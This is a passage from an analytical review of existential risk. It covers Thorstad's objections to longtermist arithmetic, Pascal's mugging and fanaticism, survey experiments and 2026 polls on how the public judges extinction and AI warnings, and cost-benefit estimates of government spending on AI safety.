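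Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by building institutions that unite countries and look further ahead. Thorstad replies that they give few details, and that the improvements people can describe are too small. India and China each have more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would be responsible for less than seven times as many people as either country's government is now. Voters might also reject a government that was much more patient than they were. Even if the risk fell, every later generation would have to keep it low, and the present generation cannot monitor or punish those that don't.

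Thorstad rates an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner among the best. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under some conditions, this reduces the risk fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while most pessimists fear new technology. Safety research can also produce dangerous technology. For example, a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, which is unlikely because safety is a global public good.

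Thorstad does not discuss whether superintelligence itself could end the time of perils, for instance by putting a single body in charge of managing every other risk. This possibility may be the best reason to expect a short period of danger, because the most hazardous part of the transition could be over in decades. Systems that reliably did what people wanted could also detect new diseases early or monitor dangerous laboratories. But the possibility is a much weaker reason to expect a risk as low as 0.01% per century, because every later system, and everyone who used one, would also have to be safe. Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the risks people worry about most today were mostly unimaginable a hundred years ago, so new ones may keep appearing. A body powerful enough to prevent all of them could also become the permanent tyranny that MacAskill and Assadi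 fear.

None of these arguments is convincing enough to make a rapid, permanent fall in risk the likeliest outcome. But it doesn't have to be. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the time of perils in the example, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20%, should value the cut at

0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × 0.1v ≈ 20v

and someone who gives it 1% should value the cut at about 2v. Thorstad's objections can therefore take away nine-tenths or even 99% of the value and still leave far more than the tenth of a century in the constant-risk model. To make the time of perils irrelevant, one would have to put its probability well below one in 2,000, and nothing in his objections supports that much confidence.

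### Other disputes about the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that several well-known calculations leave out important factors. Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸, for example, applies to the cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out at any point in a billion years. If the risk is 20% per century, the chance of lasting a hundred centuries is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion. For humanity to have just a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting the full ten million centuries, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's apparently small change is a huge one, and that it depends mostly on later generations, which nobody alive today can control. But he accepts that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false. If the risk will be tiny after this century anyway, a small reduction now is also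 a small reduction in the cumulative risk, and Bostrom's calculation works.

Thorstad also objects that people who study one risk tend to ignore the others. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed that this would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, and that without a catastrophe ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. In one of their three models, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life. Thorstad adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes and assumes that the spending affects only this century's biological risk, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1% per century, it is $1,800 to $5,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

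This correction seems right in principle, and it applies equally to AI. Making superintelligence safe does less for future generations if a plague will probably kill everyone a century later. But the size of the correction again depends on whether the other risks stay high.

Finally, Thorstad objects to estimates that assume Earth will stay full. Birth rates have fallen below two children per woman in most rich countries and are falling elsewhere, and most demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking by about 2100. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the average settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, compared with Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶. With 30 billion future people, his estimate of a hundred million lives falls to about 300, even without any later risk of extinction.

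Families might become larger again because groups that have many children make up a growing share of the population, or because technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups where they are highest, and that washing machines and disposable nappies did not reverse the trend. These are good reasons to doubt a rapid return to growth, but much weaker reasons to expect one birth rate to hold for thousands of years. If there is even a 1% chance that the population settles at a billion for the next billion years, the expected number of future lives is at least 10¹⁴.

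Even a small chance of a very large future can keep the case for reducing existential risk strong after almost any correction of this kind. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), a blog post that rejects Thorstad's conclusion, starts from the possibility of 10⁵² future people. If that figure has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of being right, it still adds 10²⁸ lives to the expected total. The dispute over fanaticism is about whether this is a strength of the argument or a sign that something has gone wrong.

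### How fast influence fades

Tarsney asks whether anyone can have a predictable effect on the distant future, and compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 healthy years of life. The alternative is to raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney deliberately makes this look difficult, and supposes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for the whole thousand years, they would raise that chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by

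0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

After the thousand years, some event will eventually end the benefit. A new catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. If such events happen at an average rate of q per year, the chance that the money still makes a difference after t more years is e^(−qt), and the difference lasts another 1 ÷ q years on average.

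Suppose that people stay on Earth and, as now, live about six billion healthy years in every calendar year. The expected benefit is then about

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ q = 0.00012 ÷ q

healthy years. It exceeds 10,000 only if q is below 0.000000012, or roughly one cancelling event every 80 million years. That is a very demanding condition. If people spread through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, however, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, and q only has to be below 0.000135, or about 1.3% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would fill each planet before they moved on to the next. If that took a thousand years each time, the limit would fall to about 0.15% per century.

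Nobody knows the true rate, q, so Tarsney also does the calculation with uncertainty about it. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that people settle the galaxy and, if they do, one chance in a thousand that q is as low as one in a million. That alone makes reducing the risk of extinction 47 times as good as public health. Adding a small chance that computers powered by whole stars will run vast numbers of happy minds makes it more than a hundred billion times as good. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future still holds, but may depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less.

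The assumption about how much money can reduce the risk is at least as important. Tarsney cites another estimate, that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A million dollars would then reduce it by 10⁻⁷, five million times as much as before. Each extra year of civilisation on Earth would add 600 expected healthy years to the benefit of that million dollars. Spending on reducing the risk would do more good than spending on public health if civilisation lasted just 17 more years, even if people never settled other galaxies or built star-powered computers.

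### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than any certain, modest good. Harris's *Summary* of a paper on the subject gives the example of a donor with £1,500. A malaria charity would spend it on mosquito nets and very probably save a life. Another charity wants to simulate brains on computers so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. If the possible gain is big enough, donating to the second charity has the higher expected value.

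Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, shows how far this can go. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, worth about one happy day to him. The mugger promises to come back tomorrow and use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in ten quadrillion. The expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

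so Pascal, who is committed to maximising expected value, hands over the wallet. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could simply have promised more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought of the problem and named it in 2007, had the mugger threaten to kill an astronomical number of people.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with the future of humanity. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a terrible plague is coming, and that the only firm close to a vaccine is owned by a brewery that is £2 short on its electricity bill. The stranger says that buying a pint would therefore save everyone. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. But there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, so buying the pint would save ten lives in expectation.

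Pascal objects that humanity would probably die out later anyway. This objection would work in the constant-risk model. At 20% per century and a billion people at a time, the pint would be worth 10⁻¹⁵ × 5 × 10⁹ lives, or a few hours of one person's life, and £2 spent on mosquito nets would do about a hundred times as much good. But Pascal says only that he is 99% sure humanity will not last the full billion years. The remaining 1% chance still makes the pint worth a tenth of a life, so he buys it. The stranger then points out that everything Pascal does, even his choice of grocery shop, might slightly change the odds of extinction. Pascal hopes that these effects cancel out, but he has no reason to think they cancel exactly.

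Two ways to avoid fanaticism are to ignore very small probabilities and to let extra value count for less as the total grows. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that any way of avoiding fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. For example, people must turn down trades that look very attractive. Suppose someone can save one life for certain, or accept a 99% chance of saving ten. Most people would take the gamble. They could then repeatedly accept a further 1% cut in their chance of success in return for ten times as many lives. After 3,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is less than one in ten trillion. Anyone who objects to the final gamble has to reject one of the trades along the way, although each looks as good as the one before.

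Wilkinson also argues that people who avoid fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. For example, if extra happy lives count for less when there have already been many, then the number of happy Egyptians helps determine whether a charity today should take a gamble. Wilkinson finds fanaticism "highly plausible" in comparison. These are real problems, and no one has found a theory that avoids all of them. But fanaticism can require handing one's wallet to a stranger who claims to be a magician, which is also a serious problem, and it is reasonable to be unsure which is worse.

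### Large efforts and small contributions

A government can act on a risk of several percent without settling how to treat very small probabilities. Suppose the chance that AI causes extinction this century is 5%, the median in the AI Impacts survey, and treaties and research together could halve it. They would then have a 2.5% chance, or one in 40, of preventing extinction. Even someone who ignored every probability below one in a million would take that chance seriously.

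The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of work by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill gives the harder example of spending $1 billion on aligning superintelligence for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism, which means letting tiny chances of enormous outcomes dominate decisions, as one of the most pressing objections to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. But governments already guard against dangers this unlikely, for example through NASA's search for large asteroids. It is harder to know that the chance is 1 in 100,000, and not one in a billion or zero.

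If $100 billion lowers the risk by one percentage point, an individual's donation of $1,000 lowers it by one in ten billion. On Tarsney's more pessimistic assumption, the figure is one in 50 million billion. Either way, the donor will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, whereas spending the same money on mosquito nets would probably have prevented at least some illness in a child.

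EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such contributions to voting, which hardly anyone considers a mugging even though a single vote almost never decides an election. The comparison works if the donor is joining an effort that could succeed. At the optimistic rate, ten million donations of $1,000 would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. If every donor refused because their own chance of making a difference was too small, the group would miss out on a reduction in risk that most of its members thought was worth the money.

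However, voters know that enough votes will elect their candidate, and past elections show roughly how close the result might be. Nobody has comparable evidence that enough donations will make superintelligence safe. Donors can still treat a contribution like a vote if they think the whole effort has a fair chance of success. But a donor who thinks it has a one-in-a-billion chance, and gives only because there might be 10⁵² future people, is much closer to Pascal in the thought experiment, who hands a mugger his wallet for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

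## Experiments on how people judge extinction and warnings about AI

Many philosophers think extinction would be far worse than the deaths it involves, but the voters and officials who decide what to fund may disagree. Parfit expected most people to reject his view that extinction is far worse than a war that kills 99% of humanity. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his prediction on the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019).

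### Parfit's comparison as an experiment

Schubert and colleagues asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% deaths or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers classed those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

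The main experiment randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. The plain version used the outcomes above. In the second, the victims were zebras. In the third, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the fourth, the team reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the fifth, it told them that survivors would have a very long future with no war, crime or depression. The team repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. It also gave the plain version and the fifth to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

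| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about how most people judge extinction. Schubert and colleagues think that people compare the numbers of deaths because they feel strongly for the victims, and that they don't think about the future unless someone brings it up.

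These percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order. Among people who saw the plain version, that was 17% of the British group and a third of the students. The pattern is the same when they are included, with British figures of 19% for the plain version, 38% to 40% for the next three and 67% for the good future.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. The American result for sterility could be due to chance. People may also care about zebras mainly as a species, in which case the zebra result is little evidence of how they feel about human victims. The plain version left out whether the survivors would recover, so some participants may have assumed they never would. The good-future version changed several things at once, because it guaranteed recovery and also added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

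Participants who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking were slightly more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought carefully. But half the British participants still disagreed after the reminder, and some philosophers who have thought about the question for years also disagree.

### How high a priority people give it

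No independent team seems to have repeated the 2019 experiment. The main follow-up, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), shares an author with the original. It includes surveys of 185 Americans in 2022, 143 Chinese people in 2023 and 251 Americans in 2024.

In each survey, 66% to 70% of respondents said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and most of the others called it neither good nor bad. When the researchers gave Americans a list of possible reasons why it would be bad, the most popular were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. So people do seem to care about the future, even if it isn't the first thing they think of.

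The priority people give to preventing extinction depends greatly on the question. In the 2022 survey, 63% agreed that it should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society, which is easy to agree with when no other issues are listed. When the 2024 participants ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

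The median American thought the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and should spend 11%. The 2% may be a reasonable guess if climate policy counts, but the world spends less than a thousandth of 1% of its income on AI safety research. Most of these people apparently believe the world spends too little on reducing extinction risks, and they may greatly overestimate how much it spends on AI safety.

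The median American participant put the chance of human extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. The median chance at which participants would make preventing extinction the top priority was higher, at 30% for Americans and 40% for Chinese participants. These thresholds are remarkably high, since a 30% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 2.4 billion lives.

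### Scope insensitivity

One possible explanation is scope insensitivity, the tendency for people's concern to rise very little as the number of victims grows. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People may have pictured a single bird covered in oil and decided what to pay based on that image. But the questionnaire also mentioned that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population, so people who thought in proportions had little reason to pay more.

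Nobody seems to have run the same kind of experiment on human deaths up to extinction. Most participants in Schubert and colleagues' study chose the difference with more deaths, so the results don't show scope insensitivity to deaths. Coleman and colleagues ran the closest test, with 1,000 Americans. Half of them first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. Everyone then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The median threshold for extinction was 20% among people who had not considered the city and 9.5% among those who had.

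The comparison evidently made people more aware of the scale of extinction, but the change was small next to the difference in deaths. Suppose someone would make the city the top priority at a 20% risk. The world has 8,000 times as many people, so the same number of expected deaths corresponds to a risk of

20% ÷ 8,000 = 0.0025%

and 9.5% is nearly 4,000 times as high. Nobody is obliged to set thresholds in this way, because only one problem can be the top priority and people may have others in mind. The experiment suggests that people are insensitive to the scale of extinction, but it falls short of proof.

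Lower thresholds did not make people give extinction more priority over healthcare, education and other present problems, and neither did a lesson in expected value. In another experiment, half of 568 Americans took a 10–15 minute course on multiplying the likelihood of a disaster by its harm. Of those who took it, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right, but their thresholds and priorities were almost the same as those of the people who didn't. The clearest effect was on estimates of the chance of extinction, with a median of 5% among people who took the course and 12% among the rest.

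Coleman and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt their suspicion that people's priorities are fairly fixed. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring a present problem) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention), people who had received no lesson or comparison averaged +0.54 in the city experiment and −0.68 in the expected value experiment two months later. Many participants may have had no settled view and answered according to what the earlier questions had brought to mind.

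### The charge that extinction distracts from present harms

If people's attention shifts this easily, warnings about extinction might draw it away from harms that AI already causes. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three AI researchers in Montreal and a vice president at Google, made this argument in the magazine *Noema* after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. They wrote that a focus on rogue superintelligence could "distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers" from dangers such as mass surveillance and disinformation. They accept some research on extinction, but oppose making it a global priority because "Governments only pass a certain number of laws each year". Rules could also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, might help keep an AI under control but make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

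*Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords has also said that fears for human existence are exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Such talk may not have caused the surge of investment in AI, since ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Even if it did, more investment need not mean less attention to present harms. The paper concedes that technology executives can cause a distraction when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

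In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how headlines about AI affect the public's views of it. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons in total. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ only in topic. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

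Headlines about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. The best evidence that the headlines distract people from immediate harms comes from the second experiment, where the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fall just missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and there was no such fall in the third experiment, which was the largest. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

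This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and the control group had already lived through a year of it. Participants also rated each danger separately, so unlike parliaments and funding bodies, they could express more concern about extinction without expressing less about anything else.

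*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. A better test would compare the money and parliamentary time devoted to discrimination or surveillance before and after the 2023 statement, allowing for the other changes that came with ChatGPT's release. The charge seems weakest for research staff, because the AI safety field is too small to have drawn many people away from other topics. It is more plausible for ministers and legislators, who have time for only a few AI bills. But governments have not simply swapped one concern for the other. The EU's AI Act, for example, has rules on hiring software and police facial recognition as well as on loss of control.

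### Polls in 2026

Polls suggest that many Americans worry about extinction but do not treat it as a political priority. For *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), YouGov asked 2,177 adults in February how concerned they were that "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Fourteen per cent were very concerned and 26% somewhat concerned. More people were very concerned about technology's effect on misinformation (63%), government surveillance (50%), the job market (30%), discrimination (26%) and dating (20%).

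In September, after the warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported much higher figures. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". This wording mentions AI and describes a less severe outcome than ending the human race, so the gap between the two polls is not evidence that concern nearly doubled. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* allows a fairer comparison over time. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

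Asking people how concerned they are also doesn't show whether they think extinction is likely or just that it would be terrible if it happened, as a comment on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports an early-summer poll of 3,008 registered voters that asked about likelihood. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two.

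People may care about the risk from AI but think their vote can do nothing about it. Fear of extinction is also not always weaker than more ordinary fears. In March, only 30% of employed Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

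In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to find out which warnings lead people to act. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Those about jobs and children did best. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate an AI takeover to their own lives. Their organisations want to mobilise the public, and the test predates the alarm of autumn 2026. The results also don't show whether the warnings are true. But if warnings about extinction move so few people, they are unlikely to draw much public concern away from other harms.

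### From online volunteers to officials and scientists

Most participants in these experiments came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Random assignment makes comparisons between groups fairly trustworthy, but the percentages may not hold for a whole country. The Chinese sample is especially weak, since only 143 people remained after 59 failed an attention check. ORI plans nationally representative surveys on human extinction as part of *The End of the World*, a project that began in 2025, and calls the existing literature "scanty".

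Officials and scientists may answer differently from the public. In the plain version of Parfit's comparison, 86% of people devoted to reducing existential risk found extinction uniquely bad, against about 20% of the public. The devoted group was small, and it is unclear whether the belief led its members to the cause or followed from it. Nobody appears to have asked civil servants or ministers the same question. They read briefings, argue with colleagues and follow official rules for valuing lives, and any of these could make them more sensitive to numbers than someone filling in a survey at home.

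Evidence about AI scientists is also limited. Field's small reading experiment comes closest, but he measured whether warnings raised experts' concern about catastrophe, not whether they lowered concern about bias.

The public's views can still affect policy even if officials do not share them. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues that voters do not consider important. Only 6% of American voters put AI among their top two issues, so politicians have little electoral reason to spend much on extinction risk, whatever they believe about it. But they would not have to persuade voters that extinction is uniquely bad, because most people already think governments should do more to prevent it, and the deaths of everyone now alive may be reason enough.

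## Cost-benefit estimates that count only people alive today

Governments routinely calculate how much to spend on preventing deaths, and their method does not depend on the vast future populations in Bostrom's calculation. Economists who have applied it to extinction from AI mostly conclude that governments should spend far more on safety. But if the benefits include the lives and wealth that AI might add, the same method sometimes favours accepting a considerable risk of extinction.

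### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure is not the price of any particular person's life, and few people could pay $10 million to escape certain death.

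Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to find the figure. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or infer it from their behavior, such as how much extra pay they require for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data and European ones on surveys. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

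The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a round $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

to each American, or $5,000 a year if people spread the payment over twenty years. Average US income is about $85,000 a head, so this is nearly 6% of it. Future generations play no part in the calculation.

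The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk. A programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth a tenth as much. The calculation also applies the price people put on tiny risks to a much larger one. Paying more than a year's income would hurt, so people would probably offer less than $100,000.

Jones compares the result with Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, largely by limiting their own activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount, and an earlier paper he co-wrote calculated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. The response to Covid shows that people will bear large costs to avoid dying, but they could see the disease killing people and knew that staying at home would help.

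### Jones's model of safety spending

In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period, usually ten years, everyone either dies or goes on to enjoy the rest of their lives. The more people have spent on safety, the lower the chance that they die. They should keep spending until another dollar would cost them as much well-being as it could be expected to save. Jones shows that this happens when

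s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the risk, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that η is at least 0.01. With a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

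For his detailed results, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

| Assumptions | Best annual spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
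| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending nothing is best if the initial risk is only 0.1%, or if money is about a fifth as effective as in the main case. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33% of the simulations. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of simulations where spending nothing was best fell to 13%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not the odds that spending is worthwhile.

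The recommended shares look much too high even on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, and at $10 million a life that is worth

0.0033 × $10 million = $33,000

or a quarter of the cost. The model seems to count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If all ten years' costs are included, the first dollar in the main case returns about 40 cents, so the best policy is to spend nothing. The same correction reduces the 1.8% from the simpler formula to about 0.2% of GDP, or roughly $56 billion a year. That is still more than a hundred times what the world's AI safety staff probably cost.

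Jones's broader conclusion can hold despite this problem, because his main case assumes a fairly low risk. At a 5% risk, the median in the AI Impacts survey, the first dollar returns about $2 even after the correction. But neither 15.8% nor the 8.1% average is a reliable basis for setting a budget.

In public, Jones has given smaller figures. He told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In the slides for a talk that May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he called $100 billion a year "easy to justify". At $10 million a life, 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so $100 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance that they all die by

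$100 billion ÷ $3,400 trillion ≈ 0.003 percentage points

or about one in 34,000. This seems a modest demand, but someone has to show that the money would meet it.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubted that anyone knows how much the spending would reduce the risk. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, his slides on Jones's paper, he praised its boldness but put question marks over the value of 0.01 for effectiveness. He also pointed out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops. A rule that delays a new model also delays its benefits to the public, and a safety budget does not include that loss.

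Lashkari also asked whether people should treat an unknown probability like a known one. A cautious government might plan for the worst plausible case. It should then spend more if that case is a high risk that money can reduce, but less if it is that safety research doesn't work. Jones also has people choose their spending once, whereas they will learn about the danger and the remedies as AI develops. A government could start with a smaller programme and expand it if the research produced results.

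### A programme for the United States

Shulman and Thornley start with a list of measures to fund. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people, and combine Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the risk is spread evenly over time, these estimates imply about a 1.85% chance of such a catastrophe in the next decade. They also imply about a 1% chance that any given American dies in one, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

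Their programme includes vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, this would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at only $7 million and discount the benefits by 7% a year for ten years:

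181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

Of this, about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today, which alone exceeds the programme's cost. If that is right, the United States would gain even from paying for the whole programme itself. Shulman and Thornley actually expect a cut of 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With a more typical value of life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be over twenty times the cost.

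The case for the programme depends entirely on the estimate that it would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend the estimate by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit the evidence about our own. They think the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them, and call this "a low bar". A cut of that size would remove about 5% of the total risk, which does not seem too much to expect from $400 billion. But on their cautious figures, the benefit to living Americans would be less than the cost if the cut were below 0.08 points.

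Only about $10 billion of the programme is for AI. Most of the rest is for pandemics, and that spending is much easier to justify. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad seem to come about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. That estimate doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster, whereas superintelligence has no comparable record to draw on. But the AI spending is small enough that it would pay for itself if it cut the risk by just 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000.

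### Longtermism and democratic government

Shulman and Thornley care about the long-term future, but they think democratic governments should not base their policy on the vast number of people who might live in it. If the loss of those people counted as overwhelming, almost any sacrifice by the present generation would be worth a tiny reduction in risk. A government that followed this reasoning might have to raise taxes sharply, cut pensions and medical care, and pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and voters would soon remove that government.

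They expect cost-benefit analysis to achieve nearly as much. The most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test, and further measures add less because they partly duplicate the first ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10% chance that an escaped disease destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system had already halved the second chance, safer laboratories would reduce the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

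Voters could still choose to do something for later generations. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, they would raise $1.65 billion a year for refuges to help survivors rebuild. This gives some weight to people's concern for the future without treating it as unlimited.

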